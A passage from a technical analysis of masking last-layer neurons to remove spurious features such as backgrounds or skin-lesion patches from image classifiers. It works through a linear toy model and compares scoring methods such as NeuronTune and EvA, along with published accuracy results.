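The last layer can't always cancel the background and still use the bird. Let $a$, $b$ and $w$ be the lists of the $a_i$, $b_i$ and $w_i$. The last layer ignores the background if $w \cdot b = 0$, and it still uses the bird if $w \cdot a \neq 0$. Weights that meet both conditions exist unless $a$ is a multiple of $b$. For example, if the only neurons left were $0.8c + 1.2s$ and $0.4c + 0.6s$, any weights that cancelled the background would also cancel the bird, because both neurons mix them in the same ratio.

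With thousands of neurons, an exact multiple would be unlikely. Darbinyan and colleagues found that a linear classifier could predict both the bird and the background well from the activations of pretrained networks. They therefore suggest that the two features are mixed linearly and that a linear transformation can separate them. The practical question is how much core signal remains after cancellation relative to the noise.

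To answer this, suppose now that each neuron has its own independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in the score then has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Scaling all the weights up makes the signal and the noise grow together, so what matters is $w \cdot a / \lVert w\rVert$. Among weights that ignore the background, the best ones point along the part of $a$ that is perpendicular to $b$:

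$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

When the weight vector has length 1, the largest possible core signal is the length of $a_\perp$. In the example, $a = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $b = (0, 1, 1.2)$, so $a_\perp \approx (0.60, -0.39, 0.33)$ and its length is about 0.79. The second entry is negative because the background neuron cancels part of the mixed one.

Masking can never increase this maximum, since it only forces some weights to be zero. Masking $z_2$ alone reduces the maximum from 0.79 to 0.60, because the last layer can then ignore the background only by giving $z_3$ a weight of zero too. Masking $z_3$ alone or masking both neurons also gives 0.60. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the best last layer that ignores the background classifies 94.3% of every group correctly before masking and 88.5% after.

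Multiplying an activation by 0.5 instead of 0 doesn't restrict the last layer in this way, because retraining can double the weight to compensate. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that scaling neurons down without fully masking them had little effect on the result of retraining.

Removing a direction from the activations discards less information than masking whole neurons. Removing only the direction $b$ still allows any last layer that ignores the background. Masking $z_2$ and $z_3$ removes both $b$ and a second direction, which contains some of the core signal. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove a related result for methods that apply a projection, which flattens the activations along chosen directions. If a linear classifier is then fitted from scratch with no penalty on its weights, its predictions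 depend only on which directions the projection removed.

If the old weights are kept, the projection's effect on the remaining directions also matters. With weights (1, 1, 1), a perpendicular projection that removes $b$ reduces the core coefficient from 1.4 to 0.53. Holsteg and colleagues propose SPLICE, a slanted projection that removes the unwanted feature without changing the activations' covariance with the label. On balanced data, where bird and background are independent, SPLICE would keep the core coefficient at 1.4.

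### Whether training finds it

Ordinary training may not find a better last layer when the data is biased. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) distinguishes suppressors, which have no statistical association with the label, from confounders, which create a spurious one. On balanced data, $z_2$ is a suppressor, and a negative weight is useful because it cancels the background in $z_3$. On biased data, $z_2$ also predicts the label by itself, which makes a positive weight useful.

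Fitting the three weights by least squares, again with noise of 0.5 on each neuron, shows the effect of both:

| Data used to fit the weights | Weights for $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | Accuracy, bird and background agree | Accuracy, they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree in 95% of images | 0.26, 0.03, 0.38 | 100.0% | 46% |
| They agree in 50% of images | 0.66, −0.39, 0.41 | 97.0% | 92.5% |

On biased data, the two effects nearly cancel and $z_2$ gets almost no weight. The mixed neuron gets the largest weight, and its background part goes uncorrected. On balanced data, $z_2$ gets a clearly negative weight. The prediction still depends slightly on the background, because removing that dependence completely would increase the effect of the noise.

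Masking $z_2$ and $z_3$ gives 88.5% in every group, which is far better for minority images than the fit on biased data but worse than the fit on balanced data. So masking helps in this model only when training would not find a last layer that cancels the background. This could happen because the training data are biased, as here, or include too few minority examples to estimate the weights. For example, Waterbirds has fewer than 60 training images of waterbirds on land, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer neurons.

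A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, like the one in DFR, can also prevent cancellation. A fit that doesn't depend on the background must either use $z_1$ alone or give both $z_2$ and $z_3$ nonzero weights. Using $z_1$ alone provides more core signal per unit of total weight, so a strong penalty leads the fit to drop the other two neurons, which has the same result as masking them.

### Redundancy

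The example exaggerates how much of the core feature masking removes, because a single mixed neuron carries more than half of the core coefficient. If 100 neurons contributed equally to $A$, masking three would reduce it by only 3%. Masking therefore removes little of the core feature when many other neurons also carry it.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a lot of redundancy in networks trained on ImageNet. They kept a random subset of neurons and fitted a new linear classifier for another task. With a random 20% of a ResNet-50's last-layer neurons, accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset with ten classes of small images, was within 5% of the full layer's. The amount of redundancy depended on the task. To keep nine-tenths of the full layer's accuracy, they could discard 90% of the neurons on CIFAR10, but only 20% on a dataset with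 102 kinds of flower. It also depended on the layer's width. A version of the network trained with only eight neurons in this layer needed almost all of them.

These results are encouraging for masking, but they come from classifiers refitted after the neurons were removed. The neurons were also chosen at random, whereas masking for spurious features targets neurons that respond to those features. If the core feature is strongest in neurons that also respond to the background, removing them lowers accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Average accuracy may also understate the damage, since Nanda and colleagues found that dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes.

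Networks also differ in how well they tolerate masking without retraining. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, then masked more and more of their units in random order. The five networks that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

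Redundancy also makes spurious features harder to remove. If many neurons each carry a little of the background, masking the few that carry the most leaves much of it in place. Masking a random half of a highly redundant layer would roughly halve both $A$ and $B$, so the background would still outweigh the bird on minority images.

### Zero or the average

Masking can set an activation to zero or another constant, usually its average. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at any constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the constants in the next layer. For a neuron in the last activation vector, zero and average masking therefore give the same $A$ and $B$. They differ only in the constant added to each class score, and refitting that constant removes the difference.

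Without refitting, setting the mixed neuron to zero can give very different predictions from setting it to its average. Activations in a ResNet's final vector are never negative, so suppose the mixed neuron is $z_3 = 2 + 0.8c + 1.2s$ and the score includes a constant of −2 to compensate. Suppose also that $z_2$ is set to zero and the noise on the score is again 0.5. If $z_3$ is also set to zero, the remaining score is $0.6c - 2$, and the network classifies almost every image as a landbird, getting only 0.3% of waterbirds right. Setting $z_3$ to 2, its average on data with equal groups, restores accuracy to 88.5% for both birds.

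The average must come from suitable data, however, because any imbalance in that data affects the score. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and about 26% have water backgrounds. With those proportions, the average of $z_3$ is about 0.99, and masking with this value gives about 21% accuracy on waterbirds.

Research on masking inside networks, where later computation is nonlinear, doesn't consistently favour either zero or the average as the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average was more damaging than fixing them at zero. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* reports that, in small networks trained on images of digits and clothing, the average was sometimes better in the first layer and zero was usually better in the second.

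Work on language models tends to favour replacing a component's activation with its average rather than with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says that using the average removes only information that varies between inputs and keeps the network closer to its usual activations.

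*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from masking. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A neuron that is active only on water backgrounds outputs zero on land, so zeroing it has the same effect on the score as moving every bird to land.

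To limit spoofing, Li and Janson replace a masked component's output with the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones. They tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by masking attention heads and larger blocks of neurons one at a time while the model completed sentences with names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. They also show that the average is the best constant if the later computation is linear and damage is measured by squared error, but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

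Their measure of damage doesn't suit the removal of spurious features, though, because it counts any change to the original predictions as a loss. In the constructed example, 94.5% of the original predictions on minority images are wrong, so a useful mask has to change them. Accuracy in each group is a better guide to which constant to use.

### Nonlinear mixtures

The linear model assumes that a neuron's response to the bird doesn't depend on the background. With two birds and two backgrounds, only one extra term is needed to describe any neuron's average activation in the four groups exactly:

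$$\bar z_i = m_i + a_i c + b_i s + g_i\,cs$$

The constant $m_i$ is the average over the four groups, and $g_i$ measures how much the response to the bird depends on the background. The $g_i$ add a term to the score with coefficient $G = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Changing the background from land to water changes the score by $2(B + G)$ for a waterbird and by $2(B - G)$ for a landbird. For the score not to depend on the background for either bird, the last layer must make both $B$ and $G$ zero, which is harder than making $B$ zero alone.

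Suppose the mixed neuron in the example passes through an activation function that sets negative values to zero:

$$z_3 = \max(0,\; 0.8c + 1.2s)$$

On water, the mixed neuron $z_3$ has an activation of 2 for a waterbird and 0.4 for a landbird. On land, its activation is 0 for both. Subtracting $z_2$ doesn't help distinguish the birds on land, because $z_2$ is also the same for both there, so only $z_1$ differs between them. With noise of 0.5 on the score and a weight of 1 on $z_1$, no choice of the other weights or the constant can raise accuracy above 88.5% for both birds on land. That is no better than masking $z_2$ and $z_3$, so in this case cancellation loses its advantage in the worst group.

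Masking a nonlinear neuron can also be useless. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 for waterbirds on water and 0 for the other three groups. Masking it doesn't change the prediction for either minority group, because its activation was already zero there. If its weight is positive, masking only removes evidence for the correct label when the image shows a waterbird on water. The minority groups can benefit only if the other weights or the constant also change.

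Researchers with group labels can check how far a neuron departs from the linear model by computing $g_i$ from its average activations. They add the averages for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, subtract the averages for the two minority groups, and divide by four. A value close to zero compared with $a_i$ and $b_i$ means the linear model describes the neuron's group averages well.

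## How do methods choose which neurons to mask, and what do they do with mixed ones?

The neuron spurious score needs a heatmap for every neuron and a map of the spurious region in every image. Other methods need less labelling because they work from the activations. They score each neuron, sometimes separately for each class, and mask it if the score passes a threshold. Whether they mask a mixed neuron depends on what the score measures and which images researchers use to calculate it.

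### Correlation with the spurious feature

The simplest rule masks neurons that are more active when the spurious feature is present. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, label each of $M$ images with $s_j = 1$ if it contains the feature and $s_j = 0$ if it doesn't. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between these labels and each unit's activations $z_{ij}$:

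$$\operatorname{corr}(z_i, s) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (z_{ij} - \bar z_i)(s_j - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (z_{ij} - \bar z_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (s_j - \bar s)^2}}$$

Ahsan and colleagues set the sparse autoencoder units with the highest correlations to zero. They mask these units because they expect that masking polysemantic neurons directly would reduce accuracy catastrophically, although they do not test this. The formula that ranks the units can also rank the neurons of the last layer.

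In the linear model, let $q$ be the correlation between bird and background in the images used for scoring. A neuron $z_i = a_i c + b_i s$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ then has

$$\operatorname{corr}(z_i, s) = \frac{a_i q + b_i}{\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2 + 2a_i b_i q + \sigma^2}}$$

The term $a_i q$ comes from the bird, and on biased data it makes a neuron that responds only to the bird look spurious. The table gives the correlations for the three neurons in the constructed example, $z_1 = 0.6c$, $z_2 = s$ and $z_3 = 0.8c + 1.2s$. "Biased" means that bird and background agree in 95% of images, so $q = 0.9$.

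| Images used for scoring | Noise | $z_1$ (core) | $z_2$ | $z_3$ (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Waterbirds only, half on water | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Without noise, the three neurons' correlations with the background barely differ on the biased data, and a threshold of 0.8 would mask all of them. With noise, the mixed neuron overtakes the pure background neuron, because the bird and the background reinforce each other in its activation. Masking only the top neuron would then remove the mixed one. On balanced data, the core neuron's correlation is zero and the background neuron ranks first. The scoring data should therefore be balanced even if the training data was not. Ahsan and colleagues use a validation set with 200 images from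 each group. Balancing the groups requires class labels as well as labels for the spurious feature.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a similar problem for classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. If the concept is correlated with the main task's label, the classifier also uses features of the main task. A classifier trained on biased Waterbirds data to recognise water would rely partly on features of the birds, so removing the features it uses would also remove some of the bird features.

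Ahsan and colleagues also try scoring with images from a single class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. This suits ISIC, where patches are common only on benign lesions. It also holds the core feature fixed, so a pure core neuron gets a correlation near zero even if one background is more common than the other. But if every image contains the same kind of bird, the score can't capture a neuron's response to the bird. In the last row of the table, the mixed neuron again ranks above the pure background neuron.

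### Comparing right and wrong predictions

NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, needs only class labels. It relies on the fact that a network with a spurious shortcut makes most of its mistakes on minority groups. For neuron $i$ and class $y$, the score is the neuron's median activation on the misclassified examples of that class minus its median on the correctly classified ones:

$$\delta_i^y = \operatorname{Med}(z_i \mid \text{class } y, \text{ misclassified}) - \operatorname{Med}(z_i \mid \text{class } y, \text{ correct})$$

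A positive score means the neuron is typically more active when the network gets the class wrong. Zheng and colleagues mask every neuron whose score is above a threshold $\lambda$ for at least one class. They set $\lambda$ to 0 by default.

We can illustrate this with the three neurons by adding constants that make their activations non-negative, as in a ResNet. Let $z_1 = 0.6 + 0.6c$, $z_2 = 1 + s$ and $z_3 = 2 + 0.8c + 1.2s$. All weights are still 1, and a constant in the score offsets the added constants.

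| Group | Usual prediction | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Right | 1.2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Waterbird on land | Wrong | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Landbird on water | Wrong | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Landbird on land | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among landbirds, the scores are 0 for the core neuron, 2 for the background neuron and 2.4 for the mixed one. Among waterbirds, they are 0, −2 and −2.4. NeuronTune would mask $z_2$ and $z_3$ because of their landbird scores. The score in this model is $2b_i$ for landbirds and $-2b_i$ for waterbirds. The bird's contribution $a_i$ cancels because both medians come from the same class. Zheng and colleagues derive the same cancellation in their own linear model. With two classes and a threshold of zero, any neuron with a nonzero $b_i$ therefore scores above the threshold for one of them, however much it also responds to the bird.

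Zheng and colleagues write that a neuron typically represents a mixture of core and spurious attributes, and that the two are inherently hard to tell apart. They do not claim that the neurons they mask are purely spurious. They call a neuron above the threshold "biased" because of when it is active. On Waterbirds, they show images for the three neurons with the highest scores in each class. The neurons for landbirds respond mainly to water, and those for waterbirds mostly to land. Because the images cover only the top-scoring neurons, they give little evidence about neurons near the threshold, where it is harder to decide what to mask.

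The cancellation also requires the misclassified birds to look as typical of their class as the others, which is unlikely. A landbird that resembles a waterbird is easier to misclassify, so a neuron that responds to waterbird shapes will tend to be more active among the mistakes. If each neuron in the example has independent noise of 0.5 and the backgrounds are balanced, the core neuron $z_1$ gets a score of about 0.15 for landbirds. This is far below the other two neurons' scores but above the default threshold of zero, so $z_1$ would be masked too. Zheng and colleagues report that zero works well in practice. A higher threshold would spare $z_1$, but the right value depends on the scale of the activations.

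NeuronTune takes the absolute value of each activation before scoring. This changes nothing for a ResNet but matters for the language model the paper also tests, whose activations can be negative. In the version of the example without constants, the absolute value of $z_3 = 0.8c + 1.2s$ is 2.0 when bird and background agree and 0.4 when they disagree. The mixed neuron's score is then −1.6 for both classes, so NeuronTune would keep it.

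The choice of images also matters. If a network fits every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' did, there are no training mistakes to compare. Zheng and colleagues normally score neurons on validation images, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.0% when they used training images. They attribute the difference to the network having memorised patterns in the training data. Part of the gain could also come from the balance of the Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird appears about equally often on each background. Balance can't explain all of it, because there was a similar gain on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced in this way, since only about 6% of the blond people in it are men, much the same as in training.

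### Comparing biased and unbiased data

He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, propose two scores for a method they call EvA. One needs a set of unbiased data. For neuron $i$ and class $k$, it compares the neuron's activations on training images of that class with its activations on unbiased images of the same class:

$$C_{ik} = -\,d\big(\phi^{\text{train}}_{ik},\, \phi^{\text{unbiased}}_{ik}\big)$$

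Here $\phi_{ik}$ is the distribution of the activations, and $d$ is the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the average distance the values in one distribution must move to match the other. The score $C_{ik}$, called consistency, is zero if the two distributions are identical and negative otherwise. EvA removes the neurons with the lowest consistency.

In the example, 95% of waterbirds in the training data are on water, but only 50% of those in the unbiased data are. To match the distributions, 45% of the values must move by $2|b_i|$, which gives a consistency of $-0.9|b_i|$. Consistency is 0 for the core neuron, −0.90 for the background neuron and −1.08 for the mixed neuron, so the mixed neuron is again masked first. He and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed features. Consistency ranks neurons by the size of their spurious part, provided the core feature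 has the same distribution in both datasets.

This last condition may not hold when one dataset was used for training and the other was not. A core neuron may respond more strongly to the birds it was trained on, and consistency would count that difference as spurious. The score also grows with the scale of the neuron's activations. Doubling the activations and halving the neuron's outgoing weights doubles its distance without changing any prediction.

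Consistency doesn't require a group label for every image, but it does require data without the spurious correlation. For Waterbirds and CelebA, He and colleagues use group labels to sample this data from the validation set, as in DFR. For BAR, a set of photographs of six actions such as climbing and fishing, they use part of the test data, where every action appears against backgrounds unlike those in training.

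### Treating confidence as a warning sign

When no unbiased data exists, EvA uses a score called evidence energy. The energy of an image $x$ is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/T}$$

where $s_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ and $T$ is a constant. Low energy means high class scores, which He and colleagues treat as high confidence. They approximate each neuron's share of the energy by multiplying its activation by the gradient. With $T = 1$, and keeping only the term for class $k$, the result is

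$$e_{ik}(x) \approx -\,p_k(x)\, w_{k,i}\, z_i(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. They average this over the training images of class $k$ and remove the neurons with the lowest values. This needs only the training images and their class labels.

For training images that the network classifies confidently, $p_k$ is close to 1, so evidence energy is almost exactly minus the neuron's average contribution to the class score. EvA removes the neurons with the largest contributions on the assumption that they are spurious. But Singla and Feizi also used average contribution to pick their most important neurons, and crowd workers labelled most of them core.

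The argument for this presumption is that networks tend to learn simple features first and that spurious features are often simple. A network trained on biased data should therefore rely most on spurious features, and they should contribute most to its confidence. He and colleagues support this with a theorem about two neurons. If the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, the theorem guarantees only that the neuron with the larger spurious contribution to the class score has the lower evidence energy with probability above one half. The proof also assumes that the two neurons' core contributions have the same average, so it does not cover a neuron with an unusually strong core contribution.

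EvA can easily remove a mixed neuron. If each neuron in the example has a weight of 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", the evidence energies for waterbirds are −1.13 for the core neuron, −1.85 for the background neuron and −3.72 for the mixed neuron, so EvA removes the mixed neuron first. If the core neuron responded twice as strongly, its evidence energy would be −2.30 and the background neuron's −1.87, so EvA would remove the core neuron before the background neuron. More generally, evidence energy selects strong core neurons for removal when the core feature is easy to learn or the training data is only mildly biased. It would also select a neuron that is highly active on every image but contains no information about either feature.

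He and colleagues compared the two scores on BAR. The correlation between low evidence energy and low consistency ranged from 0.34 for diving to 0.73 for fishing, so for diving the two scores often pick out different neurons as spurious. Part of the agreement may come from scale, because a neuron with large activations tends to have a large contribution and a large distance. Consistent with this, a neuron's average activation alone, without its weights or the network's confidence, correlated with low consistency almost as well, at 0.29 to 0.64.

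### The threshold dilemma

All these rules either keep or mask a whole neuron, so they cannot remove a mixed neuron's response to the background ($1.2s$ in $z_3$) while keeping its response to the bird ($0.8c$). On balanced data without noise, a correlation threshold of 0.9 masks only $z_2$ and keeps $z_3$. Without retraining, the constructed network then still misclassifies about a third of minority images. A threshold of 0.8 masks both neurons, which helps the minority groups more but lowers accuracy in the majority groups.

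The rules differ in how much core signal they allow masking to remove. In the linear model, NeuronTune's score and consistency depend only on $b_i$. A neuron $2c + 1.2s$ would therefore get the same scores as $z_3$, although masking it with all other weights unchanged would reduce the margin on minority images by 0.8. Correlation with the background on balanced data also depends on the core part, because a larger $a_i$ reduces it. It is only 0.51 for $2c + 1.2s$, compared with 0.83 for $z_3$.

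The earlier condition for masking a single neuron without retraining was $b_i > a_i$ when its weight and both its responses are positive. On balanced data without noise, this is equivalent to the neuron having a correlation with the background above $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Noise lowers that correlation, so it is safer to mask the neuron if it correlates more with the background than with the bird. This comparison requires group labels, and masking still removes the neuron's core signal.

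EvA sets its threshold by choosing what share of neurons to remove for each class. He et al. try several shares, retrain the last layer each time, and keep the share that does best on validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose gradually as they removed more neurons, then fell steeply beyond about 50% with evidence energy and 60% with consistency. They suggest that removing neurons beyond those points removes core features. If many neurons are mixed, some core signal was probably lost earlier too, and the remaining neurons made up for it.

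### Masking a neuron for one class only

NeuronTune masks a neuron for every class if its score is too high for any class. Zheng and colleagues argue that a neuron biased for one class cannot be a core contributor to another in a well-defined task. Their example is a neuron for the colour blue, which would be biased for the class "rectangle" but not for the class "blue". A blue rectangle would fit both labels, so the task would be ambiguous. This argument assumes that the neuron carries only one feature. A neuron that responds to both water and hooked beaks could be misleading for waterbirds and useful for recognising hawks, even if no image fits both labels.

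EvA instead sets single weights to zero. If neuron $i$ looks spurious for class $k$, EvA removes the connection $w_{k,i}$ and keeps the neuron's connections to other classes. The neuron for water and hooked beaks could then stop adding to the waterbird score and still add to the hawk score. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features helped the classifier on some classes and hurt it on others, which supports treating classes separately. On BAR, He and colleagues found that any two classes shared only a small portion of their removed neurons, and that removing neurons separately for each class gave higher accuracy than removing the same ones for all. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) makes the network unlearn a made-up class by changing only the connection that contributes most to the network's behaviour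 for that class.

Removing a connection still discards both the core and the spurious evidence that a mixed neuron provides for that class. It may also restrict the network less than it seems to once the last layer is retrained, because predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Subtracting $w_{k,i}$ from neuron $i$'s weight for every class changes all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the weight for class $k$ becomes zero. If EvA removes a neuron's connection to only one class, retraining can therefore recover any classifier that was possible before, including one that relies on the background. The neuron stops helping to distinguish two classes only if EvA removes its connections to both. On a two-class dataset such as Waterbirds, this masks the whole neuron. Removing a single connection can still matter if retraining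 stops early or penalises large weights.

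## What happens to accuracy when neurons are masked and nothing is retrained?

NeuronTune and EvA both retrain the last layer after masking, so their results don't isolate the effect of masking. Measuring that effect requires leaving the remaining weights unchanged and reporting accuracy for each group separately.

### Masking the neurons with the highest spurious scores

In their ISIC ResNet-18, Le and colleagues masked every last-layer neuron with a spurious score above 0.7 and changed nothing else. A score above 0.7 means that, on average, more than 70% of the neuron's heatmap fell on the coloured patch.

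| Group | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 3,158 | 92% | 90% | about −63 |
| Benign, patch | 2,763 | 99% | 100% | about +28 |
| Malignant, no patch | 821 | 57% | 59% | about +16 |
| Malignant, patch | 821 | 37% | 40% | about +25 |

The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages. By these counts, the gains and losses almost cancel, leaving about six more correct answers among 7,563 images.

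Turning these neurons off raised worst-group accuracy by three points but left the network about as dependent on patches as before, although Le and colleagues conclude that this step alone makes the network more robust. A patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before masking (from 57% to 37%) and by 19 points after (from 59% to 40%). For benign lesions, the accuracy gap between images with and without patches grew from 7 points to 10.

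The mask may mainly have made the network more likely to predict "malignant". In the training data, patches appear only on benign lesions, so neurons that respond to patches probably add to the benign score. Their activations are never negative, so masking them can lower the benign score even on images without patches. That would raise accuracy on malignant lesions with and without patches and lower it on benign lesions without patches, as happened here. It doesn't explain the slight rise for benign lesions with patches, but that rise may be a fraction of a point that rounding has enlarged.

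Moving the decision threshold would have had much the same effect without any masking. If the network's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, a threshold that lowered accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 92% to 90% would raise accuracy on malignant lesions to about 62% without a patch and 42% with one. Masking achieved 59% and 40%, which is hard to distinguish from the threshold's effect given the rounding.

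An image can affect the class scores only through the last-layer neurons. If inserting a patch still changes the prediction, as the remaining 19-point gap indicates, it must do so through the neurons that Le and colleagues did not mask, which have scores of 0.7 or less. Some of these could be patch neurons with misleading heatmaps, such as the one that seemed to follow the patch's edge, but others are probably mixed neurons with middling scores.

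A threshold of 0.7 masks only neurons at the top of the score range. Le and colleagues don't say how many neurons they masked, but a ResNet-18 has 512 in this layer. If 20 of them scored above 0.7 and each contributed three times as much to the spurious coefficient $B$ as the average neuron, masking all 20 would remove only $60/512 \approx 12\%$ of $B$. The actual share could be even smaller, because the score measures where a neuron's heatmap falls and ignores its weights, so a neuron that responds only to patches may have almost no influence on the prediction.

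Similarly, Le and colleagues found some critical neurons by using labels and annotated patches, but they say they could not find a complete set because they do not know how the neurons interact.

### Learning a mask with one group left out

Le and colleagues also ran the test mentioned earlier, in which they froze the network's weights and used training data with some of the images left out to learn which connections to switch off. Learning this mask is a form of training, but the remaining weights do not change. The technique comes from research on whether networks divide into modules.

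The original technique leaves out a whole class. With only two classes, that would leave one, and a network could be right every time by always giving the same answer, so Le and colleagues left out one of the two benign groups instead. They pruned the network to 80% of its weights. The table gives the accuracies from their bar chart.

| Group left out when learning the mask | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
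|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no mask) | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Benign with patch | 93% | 93% | 49% | 45% |
| Benign without patch | 18% | 99% | 87% | 62% |

Leaving out benign patched images reduced the patch's influence far more than Le and colleagues' masking of the high-scoring neurons did. They infer that the removed connections also carried evidence of malignancy because accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%.

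Class balance does not explain the fall, because leaving out the patched images raises the malignant share of the training data from 12% to 20%, which should make the network more likely to answer "malignant". A shift in the threshold could explain part of the fall, since accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 92% to 93%. Under the same normal assumption as before, a shift large enough to produce that rise would lower accuracy on malignant lesions without patches to about 54%. The other five points of the fall would come from a reduced ability to tell malignant and benign lesions apart.

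This estimate uses the numbers in the chart, but the paper's text gives an accuracy of 99% for both benign groups. If the text is right, the masked network correctly classifies 99% of benign lesions without patches and about 49% of malignant ones. The original network could also reach 99% on those benign lesions if its threshold were moved, but its accuracy on malignant ones would fall to about 23%. The masked network would therefore be much better than the original at telling these lesions apart, and there would be no sign that the mask had removed evidence of malignancy. The chart is probably more exact, because it prints a value for each group, while the text gives a single figure of about 49% for both malignant groups. Le and colleagues do not explain the difference.

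Even if the chart is right, a five-point loss is modest, and some of it may not come from mixing. Le and colleagues don't report results for a mask of the same size learned with all the groups present, so we can't tell how much accuracy the network would lose from pruning alone.

When Le and colleagues left benign images without patches out of the data used to learn the mask, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%. Every remaining benign image had a patch and no malignant image did, so the masked network could separate the classes by the patch alone, without keeping whatever else distinguishes a benign lesion. It classified 82% of benign lesions without patches as malignant, and 87% of malignant ones, so it could hardly distinguish them. It may simply have learned that a lesion without a patch is malignant. Le and colleagues instead take the drop in accuracy as proof that the network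 has a separate component for benign lesions, which the mask deleted.

That explanation is incomplete, however. A network that used only the patch would classify nearly every patched lesion as benign, but this one correctly classified 62% of malignant lesions with patches, up from 37%. It must still have used the lesion itself when a patch was present, or responded differently to the inserted patches than to the real ones on benign images.

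### Channels that affect the minority groups

Some researchers argue that a few neurons matter especially for minority groups, which seems like the kind of separation that would make masking work. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes masking a handful of channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The paper calls these channels neurons, but each is a separate filter in the network's convolutional layers. Most of them are well before the last layer.

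You et al. ranked channels in two ways. One ranking uses the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the channel's weights would affect the loss on a given group. The other uses the size of the channel's weights and ignores groups. The two rankings overlap considerably. You et al. then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the *training* images, because they wanted to study memorisation.

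With the gradient ranking, accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in a minority group but by no more than 2.15 points in a majority group. Accuracy also changed more in the minority groups when more channels were zeroed. Zeroing the ten largest channels by weight changed accuracy by 20 points for landbirds on water and 9 points for waterbirds on land, but by about 4 points or less in the majority groups. On CelebA, zeroing one to three channels changed training accuracy by 9 to 10 points in the minority group and by at most 5.3 points in any other group.

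You and colleagues conclude that a small set of critical neurons memorises the minority examples, but minority images would be more sensitive to almost any disturbance. Before masking, the network's training accuracy was 97.3% and 97.6% in the majority groups, but only 47.8% for landbirds on water and 69.6% for waterbirds on land. Many minority images must therefore lie close to the decision threshold, where a small change in the score can flip the answer. If scores are normally distributed, lowering the margin by 0.3 standard deviations in every group would lower accuracy by 11 to 12 points in the minority groups and by only 2 to 2.5 points in the majority groups. These drops are close to the largest changes they found, although the calculation assumes that the masked channels have no special connection with any group.

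Comparing training images with test images gives a better argument for memorisation. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the channels with the largest weights were zeroed.

| Channels zeroed | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
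| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, the training accuracy changed much more than the test accuracy. Closeness to the threshold can't explain this, since the test accuracy in that group was 57% and should be at least as sensitive. But the group has only about 56 training images, so the changes of 3.57, 7.15 and 10.72 points amount to two, four and six birds. For landbirds on water, which have more than three times as many training images, the difference is smaller with the second channel, and with the third the test accuracy changed more. The network also got fewer than half of these landbirds right in training, so it can't have memorised most of them.

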